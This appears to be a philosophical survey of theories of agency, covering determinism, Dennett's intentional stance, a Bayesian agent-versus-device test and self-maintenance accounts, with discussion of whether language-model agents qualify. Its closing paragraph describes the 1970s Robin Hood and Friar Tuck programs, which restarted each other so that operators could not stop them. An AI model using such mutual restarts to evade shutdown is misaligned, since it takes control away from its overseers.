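Mayr argues against Steward that making an action inevitable does not make the agent redundant. He imagines bank robbers whose threats are so dire that a clerk cannot resist opening the safe. The threats make it inevitable that the safe will open, but only because they make it inevitable that the clerk will open it. If the robbers had known the code and opened the safe themselves, the clerk would have been a bystander.

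Steward could accept the example, since her rule allows that the clerk could not help opening the safe, as long as he settled which hand to use and how fast to turn the dial. To test her view, we would have to suppose that the past had fixed every movement of his fingers. Mayr thinks that even this need not make someone passive. A person who catches a virus is passive because the crucial factor comes from outside, but someone whose actions follow from his own nature can still be active, even if he could not have done anything else.

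Mayr also finds a less demanding way to be the source of a movement in Steward's own work. She says that when someone jiggles a foot without noticing, the movement is still theirs because they could stop it or change it. This resembles Frankfurt's example of a driver who lets the car coast but is ready to steer. Mayr argues that the ability to intervene does not require the intervention to be undetermined. Even in a deterministic world, it can be true that a cat would change course if the bird moved. He agrees with Steward that explaining action by mental states alone leaves out the agent, but he doesn't think determinism is to blame.

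Kevin Mitchell, a neurogeneticist, reaches a view like Steward's from biology. In *Free Agents* (2023), he argues that physical events on the smallest scale do not fix a single future, and that this leaves room for a living thing's organisation to determine what it does. Nervous systems are noisy, and he thinks animals have evolved to use the noise, for example to vary their behaviour. Unlike Steward, he relies mainly on evidence from physics and biology. He also traces agency back to the simplest organisms, whereas she is confident only about animals above a certain level of complexity. However, neurons that behave unpredictably in an experiment are not necessarily indeterministic, since their behaviour might depend on details that nobody measured.

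### Begging the question, physics and luck

Critics accuse Steward of begging the question, because defining action as the settling of open questions rules out determinism from the start. She replies that her opponents also assume their own conclusion when they define action as movement caused by mental states. Her reply is fair, so neither side can treat its definition as an argument. She also claims that psychology favours her definition, but the evidence is mixed.

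Eagle compares agency to biological adaptation. Before Darwin, people thought that a well-adapted animal was one that a designer had fitted to its surroundings. When biologists found that no designer was needed, they dropped that assumption and went on calling animals well adapted. If people do assume that agents settle open questions, they could likewise drop that assumption and go on calling cats agents.

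Another difficulty is that if determinism and agency are incompatible, a physicist could apparently discover that nobody has ever done anything, which seems absurd. Steward accepts that physics might one day show that determinism is true, but she denies that the question belongs to physics alone. Determinism concerns every fact about the world, including that the bottle of sun lotion on her desk is nearly empty. The claim that the laws of physics fix all such facts is metaphysical. In her view, the laws limit what an animal can do but leave open exactly what it does.

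In Steward and Law (2023), *Free Will*, the philosopher Stephen Law suggests that experience supports determinism. When a planet leaves its predicted path, astronomers may find that it is being pulled by another planet, which obeys the same laws. Perhaps every apparent exception would turn out like this if people looked hard enough. Steward answers that planets are unusually orderly. Nobody can say where a banknote dropped in St Mark's Square in Venice will land, even if they know the speed and direction of the wind. She compares generalising from planets to inferring everyone's skin colour from the population of England in about 750.

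The banknote example shows only that people can't predict where the banknote will go. Its path may still be deterministic. But Steward is right that the success of astronomy does not prove determinism everywhere. Beebee concedes that anyone who stops assuming that laws cover everything that happens has much less reason to resist Steward's view.

Steward says that if physicists proved determinism beyond doubt, she would have to withdraw her claim that agency is essentially indeterministic. This is sensible, but it suggests that she is more confident that animals act than that acting requires an open future. Eagle expects that everyone else would react the same way.

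The objection from luck starts by assuming that an action is undetermined. Suppose that two cats are alike in every detail, with identical surroundings and pasts, and that one goes left round a flowerpot while the other goes right. Nothing in their pasts explains the difference, so it looks like luck. The American philosopher Laura Ekstrom made a similar point about theories on which an intention only makes an action probable. On such theories, someone who intended to do something would have to "wait to see" whether she did it.

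Steward agrees that this would be a poor sort of agency, but she blames the causal theory. If only beliefs, desires and intentions cause movements, making their connection to movements less reliable gives the agent nothing more to do. On her own view, the cat has nothing to wait for, because it settles the matter by going left.

This explains why the cat is not a spectator, but not why it went left. Perhaps there was better cover on that side, though on Steward's view the cat could have gone right anyway. Or perhaps both routes were equally good and it simply took one. The hunt is the cat's own because the cat coordinates its legs and keeps after the mouse, so a little luck of this kind doesn't undermine its agency. But if coordination is what matters, it is unclear what the open alternatives add.

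### A program with a random source

On Steward's view, a forest fire is no more an agent than the potassium is. Even if chance events among the fire's molecules left its path undetermined, the fire would not settle which way it spread.

She also denies that computers and washing machines are agents. She thinks we are speaking loosely when we say that a computer opens a program and so changes what is on its screen. One part of the machine changes another, and so on, and once we have described these changes there is nothing left for the computer as a whole to explain. Elsewhere she says that deterministic explanations are enough for machines such as vacuum cleaners and computers but not for animals. These are two different reasons for denying that a program is an agent, and a small change to the program can remove one while leaving the other.

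Suppose an engineer replaces a language model's pseudo-random numbers with numbers from a Geiger counter next to a radioactive sample. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, the earlier state of the machine and the sample would no longer determine what text comes next, yet no reader could tell the difference. If determinism were the only thing keeping the program from being an agent, this change would make it one.

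Steward does not have to accept this. On her view, an open future is necessary for agency but not sufficient, and radioactive decay is her example of something undetermined in inanimate nature. In the altered program, which fragment comes next depends on radioactive decay, and the program merely passes on the result. Events in its parts still explain everything it does, although some of those events are now random. Her main argument against computers being agents therefore doesn't rely on determinism.

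Beebee draws a distinction that might give Steward another reply. Some laws, such as those of radioactive decay, fix only the exact odds of what will happen. Beebee calls a world pseudo-deterministic if laws like these cover everything in it. Steward holds that the laws do not fix even the odds of what an agent will do, which would mean that the program with the Geiger counter is not an agent. But Beebee points out that neither settling nor top-down causation seems to require the odds to be unfixed. No one has shown that the odds of a cat turning left are unfixed either.

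Steward therefore needs her claim about wholes and parts to separate cats from computers, but her argument from coincidence makes this difficult. Billions of switches in a computer have to change in the right order. An operating system shares out memory and processor time among programs, and can stop one that interferes with the others. If we traced each switch to earlier switches, we would miss this coordination, just as we would miss a typist's by tracing each neuron. Steward's description of a higher-level system whose job is to keep its sub-systems working in harmony fits an operating system rather well.

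Steward could reply that a computer's coordination comes from its engineers, as a wheel's shape comes from the wheelwright. But a cat's coordination comes from evolution and growth, and she does not think this deprives the cat of control. She could also say that computers lack bodies in her sense, or that the only agents we know of are alive, although she allows that life may not be strictly required. Neither difference has much to do with determinism. If Mayr and Beebee are right that an animal can control its parts in a deterministic world, then determinism does not stop a program from being an agent, and Steward would have to show that living things are organised in a way that no program could be.

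## Agency as the description that explains behaviour best

Davidson, Frankfurt and Steward all look for agency in how a movement comes about, whereas Dennett starts with the task of predicting what a thing will do. In his view, a thing is a rational agent if treating it as one lets an observer predict a great deal of its behaviour, and the observer doesn't have to find anything further inside it. Determinism is no obstacle, since a system that always does the same thing in the same situation is, if anything, easier to predict.

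### Three ways to predict

Dennett describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he calls "stances". From the physical stance, one predicts from the thing's material, its present state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its designer meant it to. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring then, even without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. From the intentional stance, one works out what the thing ought to believe, given its surroundings, and what it ought to want. One then predicts that it will do whatever makes sense for something with those beliefs and desires.

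The design and intentional stances take less work than the physical stance, but they can fail where it would not. The design stance fails if a clock is broken, and the intentional stance fails if a bug makes a chess program give away its queen. To understand that mistake, a programmer has to examine the code or even the hardware.

Almost anything is slightly predictable as an agent, so Dennett reserves the term "intentional system" for whatever is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance (quoted by List). *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer.

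Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would leave that path unexplained. Similarly, saying that the flame on the row of cotton swabs wanted to reach the far end would not have let an observer predict where it would stop.

Dennett calls the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. One can describe it as a mechanism ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). The two descriptions are about equally simple, so the thermostat is a borderline case of agency.

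A chess program is much easier to predict when treated as an agent. Nobody could follow the current through all its transistors during a game, and carrying out its search by hand would take far too long. But an opponent who assumes that it knows the position and wants to win can expect it to take an undefended queen. She often can't tell which of several good moves it will choose, but she can rule out most legal moves, and she could do the same with a program written quite differently.

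The program doesn't even have to search. Orseau and colleagues point to a neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network can play at a high level without looking ahead, by turning each position into a move. It is as reactive as a thermostat, but a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers and would be much longer than "it wants to win at Go".

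The intentional stance also works well for the cat. Someone who shuts the door between a hungry cat and its bowl can predict, without any neuroscience, that the cat will look for another way round or complain until she opens the door. The stance adds nothing for the ten-line script that renames photographs.

### Choosing between the descriptions by calculation

Orseau and colleagues set the design stance aside and treat the choice between the other two stances as a statistical problem. An observer sees a system's inputs and outputs and compares two families of descriptions. A "device" description is a rule that maps the inputs and outputs so far to probabilities for the next output. An "agent" description consists of a goal, expressed as a function that scores what happens, and the assumption that the system usually chooses whatever will score best in its environment.

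M_d is the probability that the device family gave in advance to the outputs she saw, averaged over all the rules in the family. M_g is the corresponding probability for the family of goals. If she begins by thinking that "agent" and "device" are equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

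A family of descriptions that could fit almost any behaviour must spread its probability thinly, so when one behaviour occurs, it gains much less support than a family that made that behaviour likely beforehand.

The test case is a small simulated grid with walls, four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) and a triangle that can move up, down, left or right. The agent family contains four goals, one for each balloon. The device family contains rules that depend only on the triangle's last move and what is in the square ahead. These combine into 24 contexts, so there are about 280 trillion rules that always give the same move in the same context. Both families allow for mistakes.

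### Ten steps along a corridor

Suppose the triangle has just moved right along an empty corridor and now takes ten more steps to the right. Each step is the single best move towards the magenta balloon, which is some way ahead. The other three balloons are behind the triangle.

On the agent description, the observer gives a probability of 1/4 to magenta being the goal. She doesn't know how often the triangle makes mistakes, so she treats every error rate as equally likely. This gives the first correct move a probability of 1/2. After seeing it, she gives the second 2/3, the third 3/4, and so on up to 10/11 for the tenth. These ten fractions multiply to 1/11, so magenta contributes (1/4)(1/11) = 1/44, or about 0.023, to M_g. The other three goals can only add to this, so M_g is at least 1/44.

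On the device description, all ten steps fall in one context, in which the last move was to the right and the square ahead is empty. The observer knows nothing about the rule for this context, so she starts by giving each direction a probability of 1/4. After one step to the right, she gives the next one a probability of 2/5, then 3/6, and so on up to 10/13 for the tenth. The product of these ten probabilities is 3!10!/13! = 1/286, or about 0.0035.

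The probability that the triangle is an agent is then at least (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) = 13/15, or about 0.867. The agent description is more probable because, once the observer has guessed the goal, she knows which move to expect and only has to learn how reliably the triangle makes it. Under the device description, she starts with four equally likely directions and has to learn from the triangle's moves which one it tends to move in.

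Now suppose she has watched a lot of rolling balls. She replaces her device family with one rule, "if nothing is in the way, keep going in the same direction", and again treats every error rate as equally likely. Although the triangle's behaviour is the same as before, the device likelihood becomes 1/11, four times the agent likelihood, and the probability of "agent" falls to about 1/5.

A winding route would be harder to explain without an agent. If the ten best moves took the triangle through five different contexts, twice each, the original device family would start again at a probability of 1/4 in each context. Its likelihood would be at most 1/100,000, while the agent likelihood would still be at least 1/44, so the probability of "agent" would be above 0.999. The straight-line rule would fail at every bend. This agrees with the ordinary impression that *Portia*'s detour to the rock above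 the web is better evidence of a goal than a straight walk would have been.

### What the grid experiments found

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on six paths. The odds in the table follow from the likelihoods that they report.

| Path of the triangle | Verdict | Odds in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Round in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to one |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to one |
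| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to one |
| Along the walls, turning whenever one is ahead | Device | Many millions to one |
| Towards one balloon, then away to the green one | Agent, if goals can change | Hundreds of trillions to one |
| 100 random steps | Device | About 12 to one |

The clumsy journey to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the efficient journey to the magenta balloon, because the blue balloon was hard to reach even by a poor route. An agent in this sense can therefore make many mistakes.

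An agent can also change goals, provided the observer allows for that. With a fixed goal, the fifth path looked so irrational that the device description would have explained it better. When the calculation included a small chance of switching goals at each step, the agent description explained the path much better. An observer would need to make the same allowance for a cat that abandons a mouse when it hears someone opening a tin.

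The random path fits neither description well. The method has only two categories, and it classifies the path as a device because that description fits slightly better. Similarly, a high probability of "agent" can simply mean that the available device descriptions fit worse.

These results show that the formula sorts simple paths sensibly, but the test was limited. The experimenters supplied the four possible goals and did not compare the formula's classifications with human judgements. They also chose the triangle's moves, so any goal was the experimenters' own. The formula can detect that a path looks goal-directed, but not whose goal it is, just as an observer who can't see the boy pulling the strings on Frankfurt's spider can't tell that the boy is directing it.

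One could try to avoid an arbitrary choice of device rules by including every rule that a computer could follow and giving shorter ones more weight. The agent description would then have only a limited advantage, however much behaviour the observer sees. A program that works out the best moves towards a goal is itself one of these rules, so, as Orseau and colleagues note, describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by at most the length of that program.

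They also suggest penalising rules that take a long time to compute. But then everything could look like an agent, because the computation that agent descriptions use for planning isn't penalised. To compensate, they propose a penalty on goals. This may be sensible, but it is another decision by the observer.

### List's three conditions

List takes Dennett's method further and uses it to ask whether a system has free will. There are three conditions:

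1. Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to what it does.

The third condition rests on two tests. Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Without the intention, she would not have raised it, and with the same intention in slightly different circumstances, she still would have. Her intention passes both tests, so it made the difference. The exact pattern of her neural activity did not, because she could have had the same intention, and raised her arm, with a slightly different pattern.

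These are conditions for free will, but they bear on agency more widely because List thinks that anything meeting the first condition also meets the second. When political scientists explain why someone voted for a party, they assume that she had other options, compared them and picked one. Explaining behaviour in this way means treating it as a choice. List thinks the alternatives exist at the level where we describe agents, not in the underlying processes. None of the three conditions requires consciousness.

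By List's definitions, even a thermostat has beliefs and desires, but it fails a further test for free will. A system passes only if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. For a thermostat, the mechanical explanation is just as good and arguably simpler.

List excludes a simple chess computer for the same reason. One can describe it as a function that maps each position on the board to the next, without mentioning goals or choices. This exclusion is less convincing, because working out the next position normally requires the program's scoring of positions, and List concedes in a note that the goal may then still be present in the description. Nobody could write out the whole function as a table of positions, and even a complete table would not explain why the program gave up a rook, whereas "to force checkmate" would.

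List allows a system to qualify as an agent if it is too complex to explain in practice without referring to goals. AlphaGo's network might then qualify while a small chess program does not. The line between agents and other systems need not be sharp, but it would be odd if it moved whenever engineers got better at interpreting networks.

### Applying the conditions to language models

Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, applied these conditions to AI agents in 2025. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined two agents, Voyager and Spitenik. Voyager uses a language model to choose tasks in the video game Minecraft and write code to carry them out. Spitenik is a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's drones. Martela concluded that both meet all three conditions and that people must assume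 such agents have free will to understand and predict them. He thinks this applies broadly to current agents built on language models.

Voyager is a good candidate by List's test. If someone asks why it is digging for iron, "to make a better pickaxe" is a useful answer, while a list of the network's weights is not. A description of the surrounding program would also explain part of its behaviour. For example, Voyager tries again after an error because the program sends error messages back to the model. But we couldn't tell from that description which task comes next. The fictional drone is much weaker evidence, because whoever invented it also decided how it behaves.

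List is more cautious than Martela and does not claim that any current system has free will. Martela contrasts "functional free will" with a physical kind, but List thinks the term makes it sound like a lesser version of the real thing.

A language model produces nothing until somebody prompts it, which could suggest that the agency belongs to the user. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, which is still an agent when it wakes. The comparison fits an AI agent that spends hours on a task better than a model that answers one question and stops. But the animal wakes because of its own bodily processes and the season, whereas even the long-running program waits for somebody's request.

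List also says that the agent is the whole system that makes the choices, not the computer that runs it, just as a person rather than her brain has free will. This helps with deciding where a software agent begins and ends. If we can't explain Voyager's behaviour without mentioning the model, the code it writes and the results that come back, then the agent would be the whole loop rather than the file of weights.

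Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, rejects this approach to language models. Treating a system as if it had beliefs may help people predict its behaviour, but this does not show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. A thermometer's reading of 22 degrees is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet argues that a language model's text is similar, because the model only computes probabilities from patterns in its training data, and picking a word at random according to those probabilities is not making a choice.

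Picking at random is not choosing, but describing a model in terms of probabilities does not rule out describing it in terms of goals, just as describing a cat's neurons does not rule out saying that the cat has goals. Keshet must also claim that a cat's inner states mean something to the cat while a model's mean nothing to the model. Training a model to predict text does not settle this. List quotes a reply to similar doubts in which Levinstein and Herrmann argue that accurate beliefs about the world might help a model predict text, so whether it has any is "largely an empirical matter".

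Keshet also observes that a model may argue in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, and in another justify breaking them. This is more awkward for Dennett's approach, because treating a model as a believer will predict less about it if its apparent beliefs change with the wording of a question. People are inconsistent too, so this is a matter of degree. The inconsistency suggests that the intentional stance might work well for predicting how a model pursues a particular task but less well for predicting its opinions.

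Two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology criticise List's conditions on different grounds. In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that the conditions describe only "functional autonomy", the ability to pursue fixed ends flexibly without human intervention. Free will would also require an agent to revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values, which they think takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride that current AI systems lack. On their view, a goal written by a developer is not the system's own, however cleverly the system pursues it.

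This is a reasonable objection to calling such a system free, but a weaker one to calling it an agent. A cat presumably can't revise its ultimate goals in light of its values either. The critics also say List treats goal-based descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal force. That seems to be a misreading, because the third condition requires an agent's goals and beliefs to make a difference to what it does.

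### Whether agency is in the eye of the observer

Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and in the corridor, changing the device rules lowered it from 0.867 to about 0.2. Abel and colleagues (2025) hold that whether something is an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the perspective rather than of the system, so it could no longer be an objective feature of anything.

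Whether something counts as an agent can depend on an observer's assumptions without being a matter of opinion. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and people on the train and beside it can agree on both speeds. Similarly, any two observers who use the same goals, rules and starting probabilities will get the same result for the triangle.

Physics, however, also provides a way to convert a speed in one frame into a speed in another, and no frame is the correct one. A relative answer is less satisfying for agency. If people who ask whether the triangle is an agent are told that it is one relative to one set of rules and probably not relative to another, they would still want to know which set to use.

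Dennett thought that the intentional stance reveals something real. In "True Believers" (1981), he imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything a stockbroker did from the physics of his body, including every movement of his fingers as he ordered 500 shares. But if they didn't realise that he could have placed the same order with quite different movements, they would have missed a real pattern. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that agency exists only for observers who don't know enough to do the physics. It does not show that there is always one best pattern to find, and the two explanations of the triangle's ten steps cast doubt on that.

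Kagan and colleagues also object to judging agency by behaviour alone, because systems that behave identically can work very differently inside. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored table. A chess machine could in theory use such a table to make exactly the same moves as a program that searches. The formula of Orseau and colleagues would give both the same probability of being an agent. Nobody could build a table covering all of chess, but the example suggests that how a system produces its behaviour matters too.

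Their other example is weaker. The best poker player at the table may lose a game because she has bad cards, so one result can hide her ability. Her behaviour over enough games would still show how good she is.

List treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency rather than as what makes something an agent. A driving licence is similarly evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't the ability to drive. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't think gravity is just a useful explanation. On this view, when observers with different assumptions disagree about whether a system is an agent, one of them can be wrong. Finding a stored table inside the chess machine could also show that an explanation in terms of goals had been misleading.

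This deals with both main objections from Kagan and colleagues, but List then has to say what the explanation is evidence of. If it is evidence of inner states that represent the world and a goal, and that cause behaviour because they represent them, the view comes close to the causal account. The thermostat then also becomes harder to exclude, because its metal strip indicates the temperature and controls the boiler whether or not a mechanical explanation is simpler.

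## Agency as self-maintenance in living things

Some philosophers and theoretical biologists think that agency begins with self-maintenance. On their view, an agent acts to keep itself in existence, and its goals are its own because it would cease to exist if it stopped meeting them. A cat that keeps misjudging where its food is will starve, for example, whereas a thermostat's readings make no difference to whether it lasts.

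On the self-maintenance account, a bacterium is an agent. This goes further than Steward, who is confident only that animals are agents. The account seems to exclude the chess program. Fire is the hard case, because it isn't alive but helps to keep itself going.

### What a bacterium can do that a flame can't

*Inter- and En- activism* (Bickhard, 2016) begins by distinguishing two ways in which things last. A rock or an atom stays as it is until something hits it hard enough, and it would last just as well in isolation. A candle flame needs a constant flow of matter and energy, so it goes out in a sealed jar. A vat of reacting chemicals may also need a constant flow, which pumps supply from outside. The flame helps maintain its own flow, because its heat produces vapour to burn, and the rising hot air draws in oxygen and carries off waste gases.

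According to Bickhard, it first makes sense to call something good or bad for a system when the system needs maintenance to keep existing. A rock needs none, but a flame exists only while something maintains it, so whatever maintains it serves a function. Allen and Bickhard (2011) even say in *Normativity* that such a system has a stake in its own existence. They still don't count the flame as an agent, because it can only burn and has no other activity to switch to when the wax is running out.

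A bacterium stays alive by changing what it does. It tends to keep swimming if the sugar around it is getting more concentrated. If the sugar is getting less concentrated, it stops, tumbles and sets off again. This helps because swimming toward the sugar is good for the bacterium and swimming away harms it. Bickhard calls the bacterium "recursively self-maintenant", meaning that it maintains its ability to maintain itself when conditions change.

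### How a bacterium finds food

Biologists know this behaviour, called chemotaxis, best from *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It works roughly as follows:

1. Several long filaments turn anticlockwise, form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line for about a second.
2. Receptors on the cell's surface bind molecules of certain foods as it goes.
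3. Slower chemical changes adjust the receptors' sensitivity, so that their activity depends on how the present concentration compares with that of the last few seconds.
4. If the concentration has fallen, the receptors activate an enzyme, which switches on a messenger protein. The messenger makes the motors turn clockwise.
5. The bundle comes apart, and the cell tumbles and ends up pointing in a more or less random direction.
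6. If the concentration has risen, the cell produces less of the active messenger and so runs for longer before it tumbles.

The cell drifts towards the food without ever steering, because its runs towards the food last longer than its runs away from it.

A flame also moves, and its supply of fuel and air affects it. But unlike the bacterium, it doesn't compare current conditions with recent ones or switch to another activity when they get worse. When oxygen runs low, a flame gives off less heat, which weakens the draught that brings it air, whereas the bacterium's response to worsening conditions tends to improve them.

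Recovering from a disturbance is not enough to make a system adaptive, since a candle flame straightens after a puff of wind and a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore proposed a stricter test, quoted in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013). An adaptive system must distinguish changes that bring it closer to the limits of its survival from those that take it away from them, and act on the difference.

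It is not certain that the bacterium passes Di Paolo's test. In 1969 the American biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* also swims towards chemicals that resemble its food but are useless to it. Mutants that could not digest the sugar galactose still swam towards it. The mechanism detects whether certain molecules are becoming more common, which usually, but not always, means that the cell's conditions are improving. Some bacterial responses do depend on the cell's own energy supply, and these fit the test better.

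### Norms of one's own

In this debate, a norm is a standard by which something can go well or badly. Barandiaran and Egbert note that the norms for a coffee machine come from its designers and users. A machine may be broken for one purpose and work perfectly for another, and nothing in the machine determines which purpose counts. They argue that an organism's norms come from its own organisation, and built a simple model to show how.

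The model cell contains a concentration *A* of the chemicals that make up its metabolism, and food is present at a concentration *F*. The chemicals turn food into more of themselves, some of this reaction runs backwards, and the chemicals also decay. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, the rate of change of *A* is

d*A*/d*t* = −0.075*A*³ + 0.5*FA*² − *A*

If *F* stays at 1.4, a cell that starts with *A* above about 1.76 settles at *A* = 7.57, and a cell that starts below 1.76 declines to zero and dies. If *F* stays below about 1.09, every cell dies, whatever its starting *A*.

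For a cell with *A* = 5, the formula gives +3.125 at *F* = 1.4, so the cell is growing. At *F* = 1 it gives −1.875, so the cell is alive but will die unless it gets more food. Barandiaran and Egbert call this state precarious. If *A* falls too far, the cell enters a terminal state, in which food can no longer increase fast enough to save it. Every precarious state has a smallest increase in food that would save the cell, and this measures how badly the cell is doing. Behaviour follows the norm if it tends to change the food supply in the direction the cell needs.

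They then let the cell move in two ways. In the first, it runs and tumbles with some randomness. In the second, a deterministic rule always takes it straight up the food gradient, and its behaviour can follow the norm just as well. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, says that the small events inside an agent can be deterministic or random, as long as the agent's organisation channels them towards its goals.

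The model's distinction between setting a norm and following one is useful for analysing fire. A candle flame also has limits, since it goes out when oxygen falls from the usual 21 per cent of the air to roughly 16. The flame sets a norm in this sense but does nothing to follow it.

Limits of this kind may not be norms. The equation shows when the cell will die, and calling its death a failure adds a judgement that isn't in the equation. Villalobos and Ward compare two theories that both describe the organisation of living things as a circle of processes that produce one another. Enactivists conclude from this that organisms have purposes and values. The older autopoietic theory treats organisms as natural processes without goals, like rivers and lightning. Villalobos and Ward argue that the circular organisation alone does not justify the enactive conclusion. This seems right, although the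 model does explain why "bad for the bacterium" is a more natural thing to say than "bad for the rock".

### Three conditions and five cases

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set out what a system needs in order to be an agent.

The first condition is individuality. The system must set its own boundary with its surroundings, rather than rely on an observer to define it. More precisely, it must be a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other. Any of these processes would stop without the others.

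The system must also be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent does this by changing the conditions of the interaction, as a diver does by jumping off a cliff. Measuring what influences what isn't enough to distinguish the diver from someone who slips off the same cliff, since both interact with the air in much the same way as they fall. An agent also need not supply the energy, because a gliding bird acts even though the wind carries it.

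Finally, the system must regulate the interaction according to norms that come from its own organisation. Parkinson's tremors start inside a person's body but follow no such norm, so they aren't actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth satisfies one of the kitten's norms, but the cat is the one acting.

Barandiaran and colleagues themselves apply the conditions to the bacterium. The other verdicts in the table follow from their definitions, though they are open to some argument.

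| System | Individual in its own right? | Source of the interaction? | Follows norms of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Just about: heat, vapour and airflow sustain one another | Doubtful: it draws in air, but only by burning | No | No |
| Wildfire | Less clearly, since it splits and merges | Doubtful: it makes wind and dries the fuel ahead | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
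| Server process (a program that waits for requests and answers them) | No: engineers and the operating system mark it off | Partly: it can turn requests away when overloaded | No: its owners decide what counts as failure | No |
| Robot that recharges itself | No: its parts hold together whether or not it runs | Yes: it goes to the charger when its battery is low | Partly: it needs the charge, but a designer chose when it should go | No |

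The wildfire comes closer to agency than the table suggests. In the formal definition, a system regulates adaptively if it changes the conditions of its interaction in a way that helps to sustain some of its own processes, and a wildfire does this when it dries out the trees in front of it. But Barandiaran and colleagues add a requirement after the definition, that the system must compensate for departures from its norm. The wildfire doesn't meet this requirement because it dries the trees most when it is burning best, rather than in response to burning poorly.

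Under this theory, an agent needs both self-maintenance and regulation that serves it. Fire lacks regulation, though it has something like self-maintenance, and a thermostat regulates temperature but does not maintain itself, so neither qualifies. Anyone who thinks regulation is enough will count many machines as agents, and will want to know what self-maintenance adds.

### Why programs would not qualify

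People who tie agency to self-maintenance usually argue that nothing is at stake for a system that doesn't maintain itself. A language model that fails to book a flight is in the same condition afterwards as one that succeeds. Its file of weights, like a rock, lasts without any internal activity. The running program needs a constant supply of electricity, but power stations and technicians provide it. That makes the program more like Bickhard's vat of chemicals, which outside pumps keep going, than his candle flame, which helps keep itself burning.

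The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues in "Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry" (2024) that living things manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, whereas people give an algorithm both its target and the environment in which it runs. He adds that engineers deliberately isolate software from hardware, a separation that doesn't exist in an organism. Most problems in an organism's world are ill-defined, so it first has to find out what matters to it, while an algorithm receives problems that somebody has already defined.

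In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue that only cells, and organisms made of them, show even minimal agency. They exclude viruses, which can do nothing without a host. They say a machine that appears to act is expressing the agency of the people who built it. They also ask whether an AI system or its maker would judge if the system's action had succeeded. The question is easier to answer for a bacterium, because it starves if its actions fail.

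Their other argument is that every organism comes from an earlier organism, while flames can appear spontaneously. People often light one fire from another, but a fire lit with a match inherits nothing from the match that would make it burn differently from a fire started by lightning. A more serious problem is that the first cells did not come from earlier cells, and it would be strange to deny on that basis that they were agents. Bickhard, who shares much of this outlook, thinks that a system's history explains how it came to exist but does not affect whether its processes serve a function now.

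### Assigned goals and borrowed materials

Drug companies use modified *E. coli* to make human insulin, and these cells still feed and maintain themselves. A system can therefore have a goal that somebody assigned alongside goals of its own. The assigned goal may even become the system's own, as when parents push a child to learn the violin and she grows to love it. So an engineer's having supplied a program's goal doesn't settle whether the program has goals of its own. Defenders of the self-maintenance theory can reply that the child already had a life in which music could come to matter. This is a better argument than pointing to the engineer, but it relies on what the child is like now rather than on where the goal came from.

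Depending on others for power and parts also can't be enough to rule machines out as agents. Cats can't make enough taurine, which their eyes and hearts need, and have to get it from the animals they eat. Under the definition of Barandiaran and colleagues, a bacterium's sugar is part of its environment, and one could say the same of a program's electricity. The remaining difference is large but looks like a matter of degree. A cat continually rebuilds much of its body, while a robot normally rebuilds none of its own.

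Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. In their account, agency is a matter of how processes depend on one another, and those processes could be chemical reactions, patterns in a nervous system or social habits. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that their conditions don't mention being alive. She argues that this approach can show agency in groups and in systems made up of people and machines.

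Researchers in artificial life, who try to produce lifelike processes in software, robots or chemicals, ask whether software alone could have the right organisation for agency. A simulated cell is a weak example because simulated sugar doesn't nourish anything. But a program really is either running or not, and two programs can keep each other running. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes such a pair, called Robin Hood and Friar Tuck, which staff at Motorola wrote in the 1970s to expose a security flaw. Each program checked whether the other was still running and restarted it if an operator had stopped it. Stopping both at once was very difficult, so in practice the operators had to restart the whole computer.

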